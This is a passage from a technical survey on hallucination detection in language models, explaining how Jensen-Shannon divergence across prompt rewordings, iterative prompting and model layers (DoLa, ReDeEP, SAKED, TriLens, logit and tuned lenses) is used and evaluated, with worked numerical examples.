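1. Reword the question, usually by asking a language model for variants with the same meaning. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) filters the variants by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. It drops those that are too far from the original and those that nearly duplicate it or each other.
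2. Obtain an answer distribution for each wording. With multiple-choice questions, the next-token probabilities of the options are enough. With free text, one samples several answers per wording and groups them into meaning classes.
3. Compute the JSD between the original and a rewording, or average it over all pairs. Four wordings make six pairs.
4. Flag the answer if the JSD exceeds a threshold, preferably one chosen on labelled answers with the same kind of rewording.

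*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) defines the average over pairs but uses it only as a secondary check, because estimating answer distributions adds computation and error. Its main measure is the drop in the log probability of one certified answer. A detector in use can't apply this measure because it has no certified answer to track.

A simpler alternative is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the top answer changes. It ignores changes in confidence that don't change the top answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer does not flip, but the JSD is 0.021 bits. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 flips the answer with a JSD of only 0.007 bits.

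### JSD and KL divergence across layers

*Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* uses rewordings to decide when a model needs outside documents. The model rewords each question once, and the system computes the JSD between the two versions at every layer. If the JSD exceeds a threshold, the system treats a hallucination as likely and adds retrieved text; otherwise, it treats the model's own knowledge as sufficient.

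The paper plots both JSD and KL divergence against layer depth. In the hallucination cases, JSD rises sharply at around layers 15 to 25 and stays above the threshold, while in the other cases it settles below the threshold. KL divergence is high in the middle layers in both cases. The authors therefore chose JSD, and they attribute the difference to its symmetry and upper bound. Middle layers carry a lot of grammatical information, which changes with the wording even if the answer does not, and the authors argue that KL divergence exaggerates these changes because it is unbounded.

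The mechanism is plausible, but JSD's upper bound limits every large difference, whatever its cause, so it can't separate changes in grammar from changes in meaning. Symmetry isn't unique to JSD, since averaging the KL divergence in both directions is also symmetric. When two distributions are close, JSD is roughly a quarter of the KL divergence, so the two measures should rank small differences in much the same way.

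The paper lists answers for only two questions. When asked where the father of the caliph Yazid III died, the model answered "Damascus" to one wording and "Damascus, Syria" to the other, both correct. When asked where the director of a Polish film graduated, it answered "University of Warsaw" and then "Poland", but the right answer was the National Film School in Łódź. The second pair fits the hypothesis, although "Poland" is partly a vaguer answer. The reworded question was also ungrammatical ("where did him graduate from?"), which may have caused some of the divergence.

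Such plots show that JSD can separate a known answer from an unknown one where KL divergence fails, but they don't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require the AUROC of both measures on the same labelled questions. The paper also sets the threshold at 1.0 while putting JSD between 0 and 1, so no value could exceed it. The plotted quantity must be on some other scale, so nobody could safely reuse the threshold.

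The best quantitative evidence is indirect. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the JSD detector from the system lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 37.7 to 36.8 on HotpotQA and from 37.6 to 36.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Replacing it with a classifier trained on labelled examples gave 37.1 and 37.7. The JSD detector was about as useful to the system as the trained classifier, and it needed no labels. No version of the system used KL divergence, so these results can't be used to compare the two measures.

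*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) rewords the claims in an answer rather than the question, then asks a separate model how likely the source text is to support each version. The JSD between those judgments is one of several features. A combination of features that needs no training had an AUROC of 0.802 on 200 examples, but that figure does not isolate the contribution of JSD. In the trained versions, the most important feature was based on how much the source text changes the probability of the answer, not on JSD. A high JSD may also mean only that the judging model is sensitive to wording.

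### How much a harmless change matters

The method works only if correct answers stay stable when the prompt is reworded, but language models are sensitive to wording in general. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured this sensitivity with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They either swapped the gender or paraphrased one sentence, changing about the same share of tokens in each case.

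| Model | Change | Mean JSD | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Paraphrase | 0.096 | 14.1% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 8B | Gender swap | 0.101 | 14.9% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 70B | Paraphrase | 0.032 | 6.0% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 70B | Gender swap | 0.041 | 7.4% |

For the smaller model, the gender swap had no detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Without the paraphrase comparison, someone might have concluded that the model was biased.

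The paraphrase rows matter most for error detection. When a question has one right option and two wordings give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, so a flip is a warning. It does not show which wording produced the error, and the experiment did not test whether JSD predicted wrong answers. The average JSD for harmless paraphrases also varies by model, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag the average harmless paraphrase for the 8B model but not for the 70B model.

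The flip rate also depends on how heavily the question is reworded. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical triage question and from 5% to 13% on another. A detector that rewords some questions more heavily than others will therefore give those questions higher scores for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

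Other studies also find that changing the prompt changes a model's answers, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 percentage points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. That model is old, but *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and changed spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested. It also found that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier, perhaps because they standardise the language, so a model may answer the reworded question correctly and the original wrongly. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that models' choices about what to protect remained stable under rewrites of 262 prompts, but cautions that other rewordings could still affect them.

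Some evidence links stability to correctness. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analyses 132,000 prompt variations, finds that prompts with higher average performance are also more stable under changes of style. This is only indirect evidence for a detector, which has to compare questions rather than prompts. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which a model's confidence correlated with its stability across prompts. JSD across rewordings may therefore partly duplicate information already in the model's probabilities.

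### When the meaning changes

When a change to the prompt should change the answer, a high JSD is a sign that the model read the text properly, and a low one is a sign of failure. As a check on their method, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in each case description and asked, "Is this patient male?" The mean JSD exceeded that of a matched paraphrase by 0.701 for an 8B Llama model and by 0.948 for a 70B one. Changing the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, raised the 8B model's JSD by only 0.004 above the paraphrase level.

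*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses disagreement between versions of a prompt to detect ambiguous questions. A language model writes several clarifications of a question, such as "This country refers to the US" for "Who is the president of this country?" The system appends each clarification to the question, samples ten answers to each version, groups them by meaning and averages the distributions over meanings. It then splits the entropy of the average into the mean entropy of the clarified versions and the JSD between them, as researchers do when comparing several models.

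Suppose the clarifications name four countries and the model knows all four presidents. Each clarified distribution puts all its probability on a different president, so the JSD is 2 bits and the mean entropy is zero. If the question is clear but the model does not know the answer, the distributions should be spread out and nearly identical, which puts the uncertainty in the mean entropy. Hou and colleagues therefore call the JSD term aleatoric, whereas researchers who compare several models call it epistemic.

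On 200 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had marked which questions were ambiguous, the JSD term detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.717 using clarifications from GPT-4. Semantic entropy scored 0.549. The JSD term's AUROC rose to 0.898 with the annotators' own clarifications, so much of the error with GPT-4's came from poor clarifications. With GPT-4's clarifications, the term averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions but was still 0.28 for clear ones.

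To detect wrong answers, Hou and colleagues used rewordings instead of clarifications and took the total entropy of the averaged distribution as the score. On 200 factual questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.723, against 0.638 for the semantic entropy of the original wording and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.897, 0.882 and 0.581. Compared with semantic entropy, rewording helped more on the factual questions. But the score adds the JSD to the model's uncertainty within each wording, so the result does not show that JSD alone would do as well.

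*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) treats disagreement caused by the prompt's template as a separate "presentation" uncertainty, which a better template can reduce. A model may have learned the fact and been asked a clear question, yet still answer wrongly because of the format. Such errors are hard to distinguish from missing knowledge by rewording the prompt alone.

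### Feeding earlier answers back

Entropy is a less reliable signal of uncertainty when a question has several right answers, because a well-informed model will spread its probability over them. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a way around this. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) describes the method and adapts it to programs. The system samples several answers, appends each one to the original prompt, and asks again. It groups the answers by meaning and estimates the mutual information between the first answer and the second. The mutual information equals the JSD between the second-answer distributions, each weighted by the probability of the first answer that led to it.

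Suppose a model gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 each when asked for Australia's capital, and gives "Sydney" and "Melbourne" 0.5 each when asked to name a large Australian city. The entropy is 1 bit for both questions. Now suppose the model gets each question twice more, with one of its two answers in the first prompt and the other in the second. If it doesn't know the capital, it may give whichever answer it sees a probability of 0.9, and the JSD between the two resulting distributions is then 0.531 bits. For the large city, both answers are right, and ideally the probabilities stay at 0.5 with either prompt, which makes the JSD zero.

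Iterative prompting adds the model's own earlier answer to the prompt. That answer is not new evidence about the world, so it should not change the output of a model that has learned the facts, and divergence therefore indicates missing knowledge. Input clarification adds information about what the questioner meant, which should change the output even if the model has learned the facts, so the same divergence indicates ambiguity.

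Sharma and David tested iterative prompting on programming problems by correlating uncertainty scores with the share of tests that a program passed. For GPT-3.5 on easy problems, the correlation was −0.22 for mutual information and −0.56 for their version of semantic entropy. They suspect that mutual information did worse because the problems were unambiguous, leaving little aleatoric uncertainty to remove. Their estimates also need caution because their worked example gives a mutual information of 2.18 nats for three groups of programs, which exceeds the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

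The design depends on a model changing its answer to match a suggestion only when it hasn't learned the correct one. Some models might adopt almost any suggestion. For example, a model might give "Canberra" as its first answer 99% of the time and always repeat it when the prompt suggests "Canberra", but switch to "Sydney" 90% of the time when the prompt suggests "Sydney". With equal weight on the two suggestions, the JSD is 0.76 bits, a false alarm because the model's first answer is almost always correct. Weighting each suggestion by how often the model gives it as a first answer reduces the JSD to 0.07 bits, because "Sydney" seldom comes up.

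The weights do not prevent a high score when several answers are right. If the same model initially gives "Sydney" and "Melbourne" 0.5 each when asked for a large city, then gives 0.9 to whichever it sees in the prompt, the JSD is 0.531 bits. This is the same score as for the model that did not know the capital, although both cities are correct answers. A model that avoids repeating its first city would also get a high score, because mutual information measures any dependence between the answers.

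## Disagreement between the layers of one model

A language model computes each next token in a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction from the layers before the last. JSD measures how much the prediction changes between layers. This needs only one model, one prompt and one run, so it takes less computation than sampling many answers, but it works only with models whose internal values are accessible. Researchers disagree about whether a large change means that the model has retrieved a fact, that it relies too heavily on memorised facts, or that its prediction is unstable.

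### The running state and the logit lens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token of the text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer updates the list in two steps. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward sublayer then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the list instead of replacing it:

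xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the state after layer l, aˡ is the output of the attention sublayer and mˡ that of the feed-forward sublayer. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the state, multiplies it by a matrix W that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and applies softmax. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to an earlier state:

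qₗ = softmax(W · norm(xˡ))

The result is the next-token distribution the model would have produced if it had stopped at layer l. All these distributions cover the same vocabulary, so JSD can compare any two of them. Researchers have used three comparisons:

- A middle layer with the last one, JSD(qₗ, q_L), which measures how far the prediction still has to move.
- Adjacent layers, JSD(qₗ, qₗ₋₁), which measures how much one layer changes the prediction.
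- The states before and after one feed-forward sublayer, which measures the effect of that sublayer alone.

The JSD depends on which layers are compared. Suppose a model is choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the probability of its favoured answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 over three layers. The JSD between the first and last layers is 0.147 bits, but the two adjacent steps are only 0.030 and 0.047 bits. A gradual change can therefore look larger in a comparison with the final layer than in a comparison of neighbouring layers.

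As with the JSD between two models, the JSD between layers does not depend on which answer is right. If a middle layer gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each, and the final layer gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1, the JSD is 0.147 bits whichever city gets the 0.9. The JSD is the same if the model instead goes from the 0.9/0.1 split to the even one.

### DoLa: choosing a layer to subtract

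Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used JSD to change a model's output rather than to score it. They asked Meta's 32-layer LLaMA-7B who the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize was, and in which year. For the name "Wole Soyinka" and the date "1986", the JSD between the upper layers and the final one was still very high. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it was already small in the middle layers. They concluded that the upper layers may be adding factual knowledge, which their method tries to amplify.

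At each token, DoLa works as follows:

1. It computes the JSD between the final layer and every even-numbered layer in a chosen range, and selects the layer M with the largest value. The range comes from labelled validation questions. On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, it was the upper half of the stack.
2. It discards every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the highest one. This keeps out implausible tokens that happen to have risen from almost nothing.
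3. It scores each remaining token by log q_L − log q_M and applies softmax to the scores.

In the paper's example, a model must name the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" is probable in every layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the upper layers. Suppose layer M gives Seattle 0.45 and Olympia 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would choose Seattle. DoLa divides each final probability by the earlier one, which gives 1 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia. After normalization, Olympia has a probability of 8/9, or 0.89.

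If the two cities' probabilities are swapped, the final layer gives Olympia 0.45 and Seattle 0.40, but Seattle has risen from 0.05 in the earlier layer. The JSD is the same, and DoLa now changes the correct answer, Olympia, to Seattle. The method helps only if tokens whose probability rises in the late layers are right more often than the tokens they compete with.

This seemed to hold on TruthfulQA. The table gives two of the scores as percentages. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer is more probable than every false one, and MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers.

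| Model | MC1, ordinary | MC1, DoLa | MC2, ordinary | MC2, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 | 32.2 | 40.6 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 | 28.9 | 43.3 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 | 30.5 | 49.5 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 | 31.1 | 46.9 | 64.6 |

MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 barely changed except in the smallest model. DoLa therefore shifted a lot of probability towards true answers but didn't often change which answer ranked first. When the models wrote their own answers, the share that was both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 points. Part of that gain came from fewer refusals. LLaMA-33B refused 38.1% of the questions with ordinary decoding and 8.2% with DoLa, while its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

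### Later tests of DoLa

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Self-Refinement-Enhanced Knowledge Retrieval* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that DoLa raised the average truthfulness score of LLaMA-7B's answers to medical questions from 0.527 to 0.591. GPT-4 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

DoLa helped newer models less. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) reports nine scores for DoLa from seven benchmarks. With LLaMA2-7B, DoLa improved the four scores on factual benchmarks by 0.2 to 2 points and lowered the other five. With LLaMA3-8B, it was worse than ordinary decoding on all nine. MC1 fell from 39.7 to 38.4, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 65.3 to 61.4.

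DoLa also did badly at describing images. In *SAKED*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) had five vision-language models describe 500 pictures. With ordinary decoding, 11.0% of the objects the models mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 16.1% with DoLa. On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, DoLa raised the average F1 score from 0.786 to 0.802, but lowered it for the two newest models.

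Both of these 2026 teams were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune DoLa carefully. DoLa was also not designed for images. Even so, its loss on all nine scores with LLaMA3-8B is hard to reconcile with the idea that changes to a prediction in the late layers are generally improvements.

### ReDeEP: divergence across one sublayer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to answer from, but the model may still write something that the documents contradict or don't support. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied such hallucinations in cases where the documents were accurate and relevant. They suspected that the model's parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, was overriding the documents.

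Earlier research had found that feed-forward sublayers store much of this knowledge. Sun and colleagues therefore read the next-token distribution just before and just after each feed-forward sublayer and took the JSD between the two:

Pˡ = JSD(q(xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ), q(xˡ))

The parametric knowledge score is averaged over the tokens of an answer. A second score, based on attention, measures how much the model uses the documents.

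Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a set of answers with hallucinations marked by human annotators. In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was significantly higher for hallucinated answers than for truthful ones. They concluded that late feed-forward sublayers add too much stored knowledge.

To test for a causal effect, Sun and colleagues amplified the output of these sublayers and measured how improbable the truthful answers became. The effect was larger than when they amplified other feed-forward sublayers. This shows that the chosen sublayers can push the model away from truthful text. A high JSD in a normal run doesn't show that they have done so, because a sublayer that moves the prediction towards the word in the document also raises the JSD. Sun and colleagues describe their two scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

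The full detector combines the two scores in a regression, so its results don't measure the contribution of JSD alone. Sun and colleagues report that it significantly outperforms earlier detectors on RAGTruth and a second dataset. *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds on the same regression, and *InterpDetect* (2025) computes both scores for chunks of text because scoring individual tokens takes a lot of computation and misses context.

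### SAKED: divergence between neighbouring layers

Li, Kong and colleagues compare adjacent layers in models that describe images. Their cross-layer stability score is

1 − JSD(qₗ, qₗ₋₁)

so a layer that hardly changes the prediction scores close to 1. In their main example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a picture of a yellow bus and mentions people who are not there. At the word "people", the JSD between neighbours is low from layer 24 to layer 27 and rises sharply around layer 28. They read the jump as a sign that the model's knowledge is unstable.

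SAKED adds two further stability scores, both computed from attention to the image, and gives the three equal weight. At each token, it finds the layer with the highest total and the layer with the lowest. It then extrapolates from the unstable layer's token scores towards and beyond the stable layer's:

softmax[(1 + α) · scores(stable layer) − α · scores(unstable layer)]

Finally, it adds a multiple of this distribution to the model's ordinary output and picks from the 20 tokens that were originally most probable.

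On average across five models, SAKED reduced the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 11.0% to 9.7%, and the share of descriptions with at least one such object from 42.8% to 35.0%. The average F1 score on the yes/no questions rose from 0.786 to 0.850.

Li, Kong and colleagues also removed each stability score in turn, which gives some idea of how much JSD between layers contributes. Without the cross-layer score, the average share of invented objects across four models rose from 10.0% to 11.4%. About two-thirds of that rise came from InstructBLIP, and the share fell slightly for Qwen2.5-VL. The paper also reports the complete method's result on LLaVA-1.5 as 11.6% in one table and 11.0% in another. That gap is more than half the 1.1-point effect of removing the cross-layer score from the same model. The experiment supports a modest benefit for choosing layers, but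 it doesn't test whether a high JSD predicts that a word is false.

### Knowledge, over-reliance or instability

The three methods treat a large change in the late layers in incompatible ways.

| Method | What JSD compares | Task | Reading of a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | The final layer and an earlier one | Answering mostly from memory | Factual knowledge is arriving |
| ReDeEP | The states before and after a feed-forward sublayer | Answering from supplied documents | Stored knowledge is overriding the documents |
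| SAKED | Neighbouring layers | Describing images | The model's knowledge is unstable |

DoLa amplifies the change in the late layers, whereas a companion method to ReDeEP weakens the late feed-forward sublayers. SAKED may go back to an intermediate layer if that layer is the most stable.

Some of the conflict comes from differences between tasks. When a model answers from memory, its stored knowledge is the only source of a correct name or date, so the late layers have to supply it. When the answer is in a document, this knowledge may lead the late layers to replace a correct word with a wrong one. The first two readings can therefore both be true, and a high JSD should be treated in opposite ways in the two settings. But a detector can't distinguish the settings from JSD alone, and even when the model answers from memory, the late layers may retrieve a false association instead of a fact.

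Li, You and colleagues found that skipping certain deep layers of LLaMA3-8B raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which suggests that late layers can reduce accuracy. To identify these layers, they used the cosine similarity between two successive changes in the next-token distribution. Unlike JSD, this measure depends on the direction of change. It is 1 if the two changes are in the same direction and −1 if they are in opposite directions.

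Suppose there are only two possible answers, and over three layers the probability of "Canberra" goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 in one case, and from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 in another. The JSD between neighbouring layers is 0.147 bits at every step, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. The cosine between the two successive changes in the distribution is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

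DeLask blends a layer with the one before it when the cosine falls below a negative threshold. It improved all nine scores of LLaMA3-8B, but only by 0.2 to 2 points. The formula is meant to give the earlier layer more weight when the reversal is stronger. With the setting that worked best, however, it mixes the two layers almost exactly half and half for every reversal, so the strength of a reversal affects only whether the layers are blended.

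Niu and colleagues tested JSD more directly as a warning of error. For each token, they took the largest JSD between the final layer and the candidate layers, and flagged the token if this value was unusually high. Their system checked only the statements containing flagged tokens against a medical database and corrected them if necessary. The answers had an average truthfulness of 0.604 when tokens were flagged by JSD, 0.610 when they were flagged by the entropy of the final distribution, 0.603 when they were flagged by its highest probability, and 0.600 when the system checked every statement.

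The scores are too close to show which flag finds errors best, since correcting everything was no better than correcting a selection. But JSD saved time because it flagged fewer words. Looking up facts took about 14 seconds per question with JSD, 26 with entropy and 71 when the system checked every statement.

### TriLens: entropy at each layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested layer divergence as a detector on labelled answers and compared it with a rival signal. The rival method applies the logit lens to three things in each layer: the attention output aˡ, the feed-forward output mˡ and the running state xˡ. It records the entropy of each distribution without comparing layers, so a model with 32 layers yields 96 numbers per answer. A small neural network, trained on answers labelled correct or hallucinated, turns these numbers into a score.

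Entropy and JSD each miss cases that the other detects. If the most likely answer changes from "Canberra" with probability 0.9 to "Sydney" with probability 0.9 between two layers, as in case A, the JSD is high but the entropy stays the same. If every layer gives the two cities 0.5 each, as in case B, only the entropy shows that the model is undecided.

For the comparison, the team computed the JSD between each earlier layer and the last, as DoLa does, and trained the same kinds of classifier on those values. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, while a neural network can also learn how the inputs interact. The AUROCs below match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Llama-3-8B.

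| Dataset | JSD, linear | JSD, network | Entropy, linear | Entropy, network | Both, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.679 | 0.762 | 0.873 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD2 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.811 | 0.893 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 0.838 | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

JSD clearly predicts errors, but entropy predicts them better, and combining the two performs almost the same as entropy alone. Yang, Gong and colleagues also tried the JSD between the attention and feed-forward outputs within each layer, which raised AUROC by only 0.001 on average.

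JSD did worst on HaluEval. On that dataset, the middle layers already gave the same prediction as the final layer, so JSD was close to zero for both true and false answers.

Part of entropy's advantage comes from having three numbers per layer instead of one. When the linear classifier gets only the entropy of the running state, it has the same number of inputs as with JSD. Entropy still scores higher on HaluEval (0.825), SQuAD2 (0.825) and HotpotQA (0.872), but on TriviaQA the two score about the same, at roughly 0.838. Of the four datasets, the paper describes only TriviaQA as a test of recall without supporting text. Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa for this setting, where late changes should be most informative about stored knowledge.

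These AUROCs may be higher than a detector would achieve in use. During the test, the model reads prepared answers instead of writing its own, and in HaluEval the false answers come with the dataset. A model may be more uncertain about a false sentence from another source than about one it would have written itself.

### What a trained classifier adds

A classifier can learn which layers matter. The best single layer for the entropy of the running state varied widely: layer 4 for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD2, layer 10 for Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, and layer 31 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. Combining layers also raised the AUROC. For Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, it was 0.727 with the best single layer, 0.825 with a linear classifier on the running state at all layers, and 0.873 with a linear classifier that also used the two sublayer outputs.

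Replacing the linear classifier with a neural network raised the AUROC for JSD by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.03 for entropy. Whether high divergence at one layer signals a greater risk of error therefore seems to depend on the divergence at other layers. This would help explain why researchers who look at one pattern at a time reach conflicting interpretations.

*Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) compares every pair of layers. The method applies softmax directly to the numbers in each layer's state, without the logit lens, treating each position as an outcome. It then computes the KL divergence between each pair in both directions. A model with 32 layers yields a map of 1,024 values, from which a set of decision trees predicts whether the answer is correct. The softmax outputs are not token probabilities, so the divergence between two layers measures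 how different their internal patterns are, not how much the prediction has changed.

The table compares these maps with linear probing, which trains a classifier on the raw state of one layer. It gives the maps' average advantage, in percentage points, on AUPRC and the Brier score. AUPRC is another measure of how well a score separates errors from correct answers, and the Brier score measures how close the stated probabilities are to the outcomes.

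| Model | AUPRC, same dataset | AUPRC, new dataset | Brier, same dataset | Brier, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.9 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.4 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.7 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +4.3 |

Probing ranks answers slightly better than the maps on the dataset it was trained on, but slightly worse on new datasets. The two methods differ more in Brier score, so the main advantage of the maps is that they give more realistic probabilities. For the TriLens features, moving to a new dataset lowered the average AUROC from 0.907 to 0.848. A classifier can therefore apply some of what it learns to new questions, but it needs labelled answers for training, and both teams trained a separate classifier for each language model.

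Badash and colleagues also tried JSD in place of KL divergence, in seven combinations of model and dataset. KL scored higher in five, by at most 0.004 in AUPRC. JSD scored higher in the other two, once by 0.029, and had the higher average across all seven. They still preferred KL. The choice of divergence appears to matter little once a classifier is given the whole map.

For Mistral-7B, the classifier relied mostly on comparisons between nearby layers, as SAKED does, but for Qwen3-14B, comparisons between distant layers remained important.

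### When the readout misleads

The logit lens applies the model's output step to a middle layer's state, although the model normally applies that step only to the last layer's state. This is reasonable only if the middle layer represents "Canberra" in the same form as the last layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that it may not, because a layer can store information in any form the next layers can use, and only the last few layers have to match the output step.

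A small example shows how this produces a false divergence. Suppose the state has three numbers, and the output step uses the first as the score for "Canberra" and the second as the score for "Sydney", and ignores the third. A middle layer has already computed the answer "Canberra" but stores it in the third number, so its state is (0, 0, 2.2). The logit lens gets two scores of zero and returns (0.5, 0.5). A later layer copies the third number into the first, giving (2.2, 0, 2.2), and the lens returns (0.9, 0.1). The JSD is again 0.147 bits, although the later layer added no information about Australia and only put the answer where the output step uses it.

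Such conversions have to happen before the end of the stack, where DoLa, ReDeEP and SAKED also find their most important changes. Some of the late divergence that they interpret as knowledge or instability may therefore be conversion. This also applies to the sublayer comparison in ReDeEP, since a feed-forward sublayer can do the converting. By contrast, *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* compares the distributions for two wordings of a question at the same layer, so a conversion between layers can't create a difference on its own.

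As Petrowitsch and colleagues report, Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the logit lens favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. They also found that the further apart two layers are, the more the statistics of their internal states differ.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a linear map plus a constant, trained to make that layer's distribution match the final output as closely as possible. In the example, the tuned lens would learn to use the third number and return (0.9, 0.1) at the middle layer, removing the false divergence.

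The same training can also hide a real change. If a middle layer represents only that the question is about Australia's capital, and the final answer is nearly always "Canberra", the tuned lens can learn to output "Canberra" before the model has retrieved it. Gurnee and colleagues made this objection in 2026. As Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise it, the tuned lens relies on correlation and tends to skip ahead to the final answer.

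Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens to follow cause and effect instead. They make a very small change to the state at a layer, compute how the final state changes in response, and average this effect over a large body of ordinary text. The result is one matrix Jₗ for each layer, and the readout becomes

softmax(W · norm(Jₗ xˡ))

The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves the state unchanged. In the example, changing the third number changes the first number of the final state, so the J-lens also detects "Canberra" early. A successor, the J++-lens, reduces noise by averaging separately over eight groups of similar states and giving more weight to the groups whose readouts make sense. Fitting those weights requires labelled tasks.

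These lenses correct the mismatch only on average, since each replaces all the remaining layers with a single matrix. They can also introduce errors. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used them to look for hidden behaviours planted in a model, the J-lens often ranked the relevant words higher within a layer, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. This kind of bias would make the layers' distributions more alike and lower the JSD between them. DoLa, ReDeEP, SAKED and TriLens all use the plain logit lens.

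## From token scores to a score for the whole answer: sum, mean and count

Comparing next-token distributions between models, prompts or layers gives one JSD value per token. A detector has to accept or flag a whole answer, so it needs a rule that combines the token values into a single score. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of which tokens the rule covers from the choice of how it combines their values. Either choice can change which of two answers looks less reliable.

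### Sum, mean, maximum and count

An answer has T tokens, and dₜ is the JSD at token t. The sum is Σ dₜ, the mean is the sum divided by T, and the maximum is the largest dₜ. The count is the number of tokens whose dₜ exceeds a threshold θ. The table applies all four rules to three invented answers, with JSD in bits and θ = 0.5.

| Answer | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens, all at 0.02 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
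| 5 tokens, one at 0.9 and the rest at 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 300 tokens, three at 0.9 and the rest at 0.02 | 8.64 | 0.029 | 0.9 | 3 |

The sum makes the first answer look far more suspicious than the second, although the two distributions never differ much at any token in the first answer. The other three rules reverse that order. The mean dilutes a few strong disagreements in a long text. The third answer has three tokens at 0.9, yet its mean is less than a sixth of the second answer's. The maximum doesn't distinguish one strong disagreement from three. The count does, but it leaves out every token below the threshold, so a token at 0.51 adds one to the count and a token at 0.49 adds nothing.

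Unlike the mean, the sum, count and maximum of the token scores tend to rise with the length of the answer simply because there are more tokens. Suppose that harmless differences in wording independently give 1% of tokens a score above 0.5. A 5-token answer then has a 5% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 300-token answer has a 95% chance. A detector that flags any answer with a maximum above 0.5 would flag nearly every long answer.

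The best rule for combining token scores depends on where the errors are. If a model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the error is in one word, and averaging over the whole sentence dilutes that word's JSD. Xia and colleagues describe work in which a few positions have most of the influence on whether the rest of the text goes wrong. That favours rules that respond to individual tokens, such as the maximum and the count, and choosing the important tokens before combining their scores.

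### Why token divergences do not add up to the divergence between answers

The sum of the token JSDs is not the JSD between two models' distributions over whole answers, even though JSD is measured in bits and bits often add up. With equal weights, the JSD between two models can't exceed 1 bit, however long their answers are, but the token JSDs of the first answer in the table sum to 6 bits.

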